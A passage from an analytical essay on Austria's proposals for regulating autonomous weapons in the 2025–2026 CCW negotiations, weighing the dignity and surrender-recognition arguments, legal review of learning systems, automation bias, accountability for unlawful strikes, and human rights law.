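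The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It mentions the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A machine that cannot recognise a surrender would in effect deny quarter to everyone it attacks, even if nobody ordered it. The ICRC adds that these weapons could spread to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals who observe no law.

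This argument justifies distinguishing between people and tanks much better than the dignity argument does. A tank remains a military object from one hour to the next, while a person can become protected within seconds by surrendering. But it is hard to see why being killed because of a match to a target profile would violate an infantryman's dignity more than that of a tank's crew.

Better technology could also, in principle, invalidate the argument. If engineers built a weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do, only the argument from dignity would remain.

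### Would machines harm fewer civilians?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave better in battle than people. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait before firing when in doubt, and it feels no fear or anger. As evidence that soldiers sometimes behave badly, Arkin cited an American army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Russia similarly tells the CCW that autonomous weapons can reduce harm.

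Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave the best-known reply in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that even if these weapons saved lives on average, states would have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines, which "lack morality and mortality", decide whom to kill.

This is a coherent answer to Arkin. The law already forbids anyone to target civilians, so the ban mainly protects the dignity of enemy combatants. But if Arkin is right, the ban would also lead to the deaths of civilians whom a more careful machine would have spared. Someone who defends the ban purely on grounds of dignity has to accept those deaths, and Austria has never said how many it would accept.

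An army could keep much of the accuracy gained from better sensors without letting a machine choose whom to attack. Software would be allowed to stop an attack when it detects a child or a raised hand, but only a person could start one. This fails when the enemy jams the radio link and the drone must act alone or not at all, which is when armies most want autonomy.

Arkin's argument is also a prediction about future machines. Arkin has supported a moratorium until they meet the required standard, and nobody has publicly shown that a weapon can reliably recognise surrender in real combat. The legal argument therefore holds for now, and Austria does not need to claim that dignity matters more than lives.

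### Are artillery and mines any more respectful?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher raised a different doubt in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), arguing that it hardly matters to the victim whether a bomb comes from an autonomous or a piloted aircraft. A gunner who shells a trench twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it and has no chance to show them empathy. If such shelling is compatible with their dignity, Austria must explain why an attack by an autonomous weapon would not be.

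One reply is that a person chose to fire at that trench. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that an attacker owes even an enemy a minimal personal relation, in which one human being has decided to use force against another, and that using a robot may break that relation. Sparrow conceded that ideas about respect depend partly on convention. The gunner's decision may be minimal, but the gunner can refuse to fire and can be asked afterwards why that trench was the target.

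Mines are a harder comparison, because nobody chooses the victim of a mine. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons in much the same way, as weapons whose strike the victim triggers. This resemblance helps Austria, since most states have renounced anti-personnel mines. But they did so mainly because mines went on killing civilians for decades after wars had ended, not because mines violate the dignity of the soldiers who step on them. The precedent supports a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence, but it is weak evidence that such weapons violate human dignity.

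In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is critical of autonomous weapons, concluded that they offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too and the concept is ambiguous. She therefore sensibly advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Austria follows this advice in its speeches, where it also emphasises the difficulty of recognising protected people, but its proposed rule mentions only dignity, humanity and public conscience.

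### No rule on targeting people in the Geneva text

The September 2026 elements appear to contain no rule on targeting people as such. The ICRC complained in August that the draft had none and proposed one. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch did not mention any when he presented the adopted report. The general law still forbids using any weapon to attack civilians or anyone who has surrendered.

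Earlier drafts had come a little closer. The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS restated the Martens Clause, though only as a general reminder, and prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. Under it, states should also show "due regard for ethical considerations" and restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read strictly, the restriction to objects would have ruled out all attacks on people, including combatants, but it was only a recommendation, and its stated purpose was to protect civilians. Even this restriction had disappeared by August, when the ICRC asked for a similar limit to be put back. Human Rights Watch reported that the reference to ethics was removed in the final negotiations.

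The gap remained even though some participants had asked for an explicit ban on anti-personnel systems at consultations in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Austria did not press the point on 3 September, when the Chair invited first reactions to the revised draft. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate calls the text a "minimum basis" and particularly regrets the deletion of a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. The Chair had asked speakers for only a few points each, so the statement is weak evidence of Austria's priorities.

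The dispute over lethality also affects this prohibition, because the adopted characterisation, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, covers only systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A ban added to the Geneva text would therefore not cover a drone that cannot kill but picks individuals out of a crowd and fires a stun weapon at them.

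## Regulating all other autonomous weapons and keeping people accountable

States could keep any autonomous weapon that neither ban covers, but Austria would impose duties at every stage from research to use. Austria told the New York consultations in 2025 that people make many of the key decisions about how such a weapon operates long before it reaches a battlefield. A commander can limit where and when the weapon operates, as Austria's conditions for control require, but cannot fix a flaw introduced when its software was trained.

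### Duties during development

Austria wants developers to follow legal requirements from the earliest stage, partly to save money, because legal reviews usually come after design and testing, when faults are expensive to correct. Private companies supply much of the technology, and many components also have civilian uses, so states would have to make sure everyone involved knows what international law requires. Contracts could help with this. A notice for an event by the research institute SIPRI, posted on the UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase in which armies specify how people and machines will interact.

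Austria also asks states to ensure the "integrity, quality and veracity" of training data, including synthetic data, but has not proposed a way to measure them. Synthetic data are examples that a computer generates. A developer might use them to train a program to recognise surrendering soldiers on a thermal camera, because armies have few recordings of real surrenders at night. If every simulated soldier raises both arms, the program may fail to recognise a real soldier who surrenders with a broken arm.

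Poor data can also cause algorithmic bias, in which a program makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. It might, for example, have learned what fighters look like mainly from men wearing one region's clothes. Austria wants states to prevent, detect and reduce such bias, and suggests that military and civilian experts work on it together. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots accepts that developers can reduce bias but argues that they cannot eliminate it, and that this is a reason to ban weapons that target people. That is a fair point about such weapons, because the remaining errors would keep falling on the same group.

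Austria would also require protection against cyberattacks and false data. An enemy who feeds a drone fake signals may be able to choose its target, which would make the commander's careful assessment of the area largely useless.

Austria is concerned that autonomous weapons will spread to more states and to armed groups, partly because of their price. Kmentt expects manufacturers to sell them fairly cheaply, so that they will "proliferate easily". In New York, Austria asked, without answering, whether export controls would be effective or whether states had to deal with the problem during development. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is a useful precedent because it forbids states to transfer them to anyone. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS had a weaker equivalent, under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use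 lawfully.

The Chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Armenia regretted that the text did not address transfers and the risk that weapons end up with unauthorised users. India also wanted to add something on this and saw no objection from other delegations, but acknowledged that time was short, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

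Austria cites escalation as a reason for regulation but has proposed no specific duty to address it. Its delegates warned that the speed of these weapons could lead to "machine-to-machine interactions" that spiral into a larger confrontation, whereas people would look for a way out. For example, two navies' defensive systems might exchange fire before either government knew who had started it. Some of Austria's general limits would help, since a system that may strike only once cannot keep up an exchange of fire.

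### Legal review, and review again

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Ukraine's delegate told the Group in September that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures and some parties have none, according to the United Nations transcript.

The reviewers depend on tests, and tests of rare events need to be large. If a program recognises 300 simulated surrenders out of 300, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its error rate on similar surrenders is below about 1%. Mexico and Ukraine therefore wanted the Geneva text to require realistic simulations. Stop Killer Robots went further and told the Group that simulations can indicate only how simpler, rule-following systems will behave. That claim seems too strong, because a large test can measure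 how often a learned program errs even when nobody can explain the errors. Stop Killer Robots is right, though, that the result may not carry over to a battlefield that differs from the test.

Austria also wants states to "constantly review and reassess" changes in a weapon's functioning, including changes to its datasets. It told the New York meeting that, besides the limits on learning during operations, states had not settled when a learning system needs a new legal review.

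A hypothetical drone shows why that is difficult. The drone hunts armed soldiers inside an area its commander has marked on a map. (Austria's dignity ban might already prohibit it, depending on how broadly states read that rule.) Before approval, its program classified 9,702 of 10,000 test recordings correctly, including 99 of the 100 that showed people surrendering. The manufacturer then sends an update that raises the total to 9,762, so the army assumes the weapon has improved and skips the review. But the updated program recognises only 60 of the 100 surrenders. The total rose because the program classifies 99 more of the other 9,900 recordings correctly.

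The December draft called for a review when a modification had a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its effects. In September the Chair adopted "material", which the United Kingdom considered more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. Under either word, an army that looks only at the total could miss a harmful change. Gradual changes could also escape review. If each of 39 small updates caused the drone to miss one more surrender in a hundred, none might seem material by itself, yet the result would be the same. Reviewers would have to compare every new version with the one they originally approved, and check the results for protected people separately.

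Türkiye stated before the adoption in September that the limit on changing a weapon's mission parameters does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, such as navigation and self-protection. Applied to learning during operations, this seems harmless if a drone is learning to compensate for wind, but not if it keeps adjusting how it recognises an armed soldier. Its parameters would still be "armed soldiers in this area", even though the set of people it would attack had changed. A treaty could let a weapon learn to fly better during operations but prohibit changes to whatever it uses to recognise targets. Austria has not proposed this or any other line between permitted and prohibited learning.

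### Automation bias and nominal human input

Austria wants states to train personnel at all relevant levels, and the training must counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members, after the system misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. British investigators found that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

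Austria calls automation bias one of the biggest challenges in using autonomous weapons. It also wants rules that nobody can evade through "nominal human input", such as having a person approve whatever the machine proposes. An operator who has to approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each. More time would not help much if the screen showed only the machine's label, because the operator would have nothing to check it against.

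Austria offers no test for whether a human's input is only nominal, but an army could test for this by mixing known false targets into the system's proposed targets during exercises. If an operator approves 98% of the correct proposals and 97% of the false ones, the operator's review adds almost nothing to the system's choice of targets.

Under Austria's definition, the treaty would cover weapons that apply force "without further human intervention". If one click counts as intervention, a manufacturer could take a weapon out of the treaty by adding a button. States would therefore have to judge whether the human input is real when they decide what counts as an autonomous weapon, before they apply the rules on its use. The definition leaves out software that only recommends targets, but Austria asks for measures on accountability and bias for such software in a separate submission on military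 AI.

### Who answers for a strike on surrendering soldiers?

Six weeks after the update, a commander sends the drone over a wood where enemy infantry are holding out. Ten soldiers walk out with their hands up, some with rifles still slung over their shoulders, and the drone kills them.

If an infantryman had fired, investigators would ask what he saw, because killing people who have surrendered is a war crime if the killer knows that they have. The drone cannot have knowledge in the legal sense, and it cannot be put on trial. Austria wrote in 2024 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines or algorithms", since the law applies to people. Few states dispute this. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) recounts that the Group had already adopted it as a guiding principle in 2019. The difficulty is finding a person whose conduct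 meets the conditions for liability.

The commander is the obvious person to prosecute. If the commander knew that the drone now misses four surrenders in ten and expected the enemy to give up, a prosecutor has a strong case. If the commander had seen only the improved total, he or she lacked that knowledge. A commander who has heard rumours about the update and asks no questions falls between these two cases. International courts differ on whether such recklessness is enough to convict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for some unlawful attacks, while the International Criminal Court's default rule requires intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

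The operator was watching the video, and is quite likely to be liable if they saw the raised hands, had time to abort and let the attack continue. But the label on the screen was "hostile, 97%", and an operator who honestly believed it did not know that the men were surrendering. Automation bias makes operators more likely to believe a wrong label, and that belief makes a conviction less likely.

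The developers wrote the update far from the war. They were careless not to test surrenders separately, but such carelessness is not normally a war crime. If they found the fault and hid it from the army, they might face charges of fraud, and perhaps of complicity if a prosecutor could prove what they expected to happen. Victims' families could try a civil suit, but in the United States a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. A contractor would lose that protection if it hid the fault, but might keep it if it had never looked for one.

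The strongest case for liability is against the state. Governments are responsible for what their armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I provides for compensation when those forces break the law. No court has to find an individual guilty. But state liability would not send anyone to prison, and the families would usually need their own government to press the claim. The state could also argue that a reasonable mistake of fact broke no rule.

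Austria also worries that actors might "deliberately use AWS to diffuse accountability". Suppose the commander wanted no prisoners, chose this drone because of its fault and told each subordinate only part of the plan. The law is adequate in that case because the commander had intent, and the prosecutor's difficulty is proving it. An honest commander presents a different problem, because even complete evidence would show that the commander did not know about the fault.

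### Does control beforehand make liability possible?

Opponents of new rules reply that existing law covers such cases. Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that humans are still responsible when no one controls a particular engagement, because people program the weapon and decide to launch it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders are also responsible for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

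But command responsibility concerns crimes that subordinates commit. A drone cannot commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake has not committed one either, so in that case the commander has no crime to answer for. The state is still responsible, as the example shows, and that may be enough for someone who mainly wants compensation.

A better objection is that ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. When a shell with a hidden defect hits a field hospital, there may be nobody to convict, and no one proposes a treaty for that reason. Autonomy differs from a defect that spoils one shot because it removes the person best placed to notice the surrender. The drone's program replaces a judgement that a soldier would otherwise have made and could have answered for.

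Austria replies that states can achieve accountability through meaningful human control, which requires in particular that those who authorise force "can explain and predict its foreseeable effects". According to the United Nations transcript, Panama told the Group in September that control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible. The campaign statement in Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) also says that accountability is possible only with such control.

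Austria's duties would have made a difference in the wood. A new review after the update should have found the drop from 99 to 60, and the training duty should have made sure the commander knew about it. The commander would then either have kept the drone away from soldiers who might surrender or have launched it with the knowledge that a prosecutor would need to prove. At present, commanders may be legally safer if they avoid learning about a weapon's faults, and the duties would remove that incentive.

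The reply is weaker if the army reviews the update conscientiously and still misses the fault, perhaps because every test surrender involved two raised arms. Nobody is then criminally liable, just as with the defective shell. The reply is also incomplete if officials skip the review, because the state has then broken the treaty but the officials have committed no crime unless national law creates one. The CCW's amended protocol on mines obliges states to impose criminal penalties on people who break its rules and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. A copy of that clause would not cover the strike, both because the victims were soldiers and because nobody killed them wilfully. To cover these cases, negotiators would have to make it an offence to field a weapon recklessly or without the required review. Austria has not asked for this. It told the New York meeting that the matter needs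 further examination and asked how states could best address it.

### Police use, the right to life and the right to a remedy

Austria wants the treaty's legal framework to include human rights law and criminal law because it considers the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict highly likely. It also cites the dual-use nature of the technology and the major role of private industry. In armed conflict, a soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy combatant, but police may use lethal force only as a last resort, so an officer could not lawfully shoot a sleeping suspect. A drone that attacks anyone with a rifle might therefore pass a military review and still be unlawful at a border post. Austria adds that force from an unreliable weapon could be arbitrary and so violate the right to life.

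A court can also find a violation of human rights law when nobody has committed a crime. British soldiers shot three IRA members in Gibraltar because they mistakenly believed the three were about to set off a bomb. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life through the way the authorities had controlled and organised the operation. A similar argument would fit the drone strike well, because the failure there was in the preparation. However, states disagree about how far human rights law applies to fighting abroad.

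The right to an effective remedy depends on finding out what happened. The United Kingdom said in September that a system is usually called "traceable" if people can reconstruct its data history and decision logic. The final Geneva text no longer includes traceability, and without records that allow this reconstruction, the families of the ten soldiers might never learn whether the update, the operator or the commander was at fault.

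A CCW protocol is a poor place to regulate the police because the convention covers armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances. In the last week, Bangladesh and Panama wanted the rule on use to refer to international law in general. Israel objected that this could import obligations from other legal regimes, and the United States proposed referring to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch describes the final text as limited to humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch presented the text's requirement of control as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That wording might leave some room for human rights law in wartime, but under either description the text does not cover the police.

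Austria asked the New York meeting which human rights gaps would remain after a two-tier CCW treaty with comprehensive weapons reviews. The main gap would be police use. A ban on making or transferring certain weapons would narrow it, since police forces could not easily buy weapons that nobody may produce. But the deleted paragraph was the part of the draft closest to such a ban.

### Duties and recommendations in the Geneva text

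In the December 2025 draft, the measures for reducing risk were all recommendations, while several of the provisions on accountability were duties.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Should | Among the "must" paragraphs that Türkiye listed |
| Review of modified weapons | Should, if the impact is "significant" | Chair's draft used "material" |
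| Testing, guidance and training | Should, so that people understand the weapon | Chair's draft asked that people *can* understand it |
| Measures against data bias and automation bias | Should, "as much as possible" | Ukraine asked for "must" |
| Individual accountability within a chain of command | Must | Türkiye read the "must" paragraphs as existing obligations |
| Suppressing violations and investigating incidents | Must | Chair adjusted the wording to differing national obligations |

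Understandable interfaces for operators were also only a recommendation in December, although they are one of the better defences against automation bias. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants objected in January to treating legal reviews, testing and training as optional. Others wanted users to be retrained when an AI system changes. Ukraine argued for a duty to reduce bias on the grounds that this is part of the precautions humanitarian law already requires. India said in September that the risk-reduction measures had received less attention than other parts of the text and needed more discussion.

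The change on legal reviews looks like a gain for Austria, though Türkiye interprets it as creating no duty to review weapons for states that don't already have one. Türkiye also declared that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Austria wants an international framework that regularly reviews how states carry out their duties, but outsiders would find it hard to judge a weapon's training data without seeing any of it.

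The December draft also required states to take all its rules into account in "design, development, and use". Human Rights Watch reports that the final version omits the references to design and development. The text still has measures for various stages of a weapon's life, as In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting, but it no longer has the wording that most clearly supported Austria's idea that legal duties begin with the designers.
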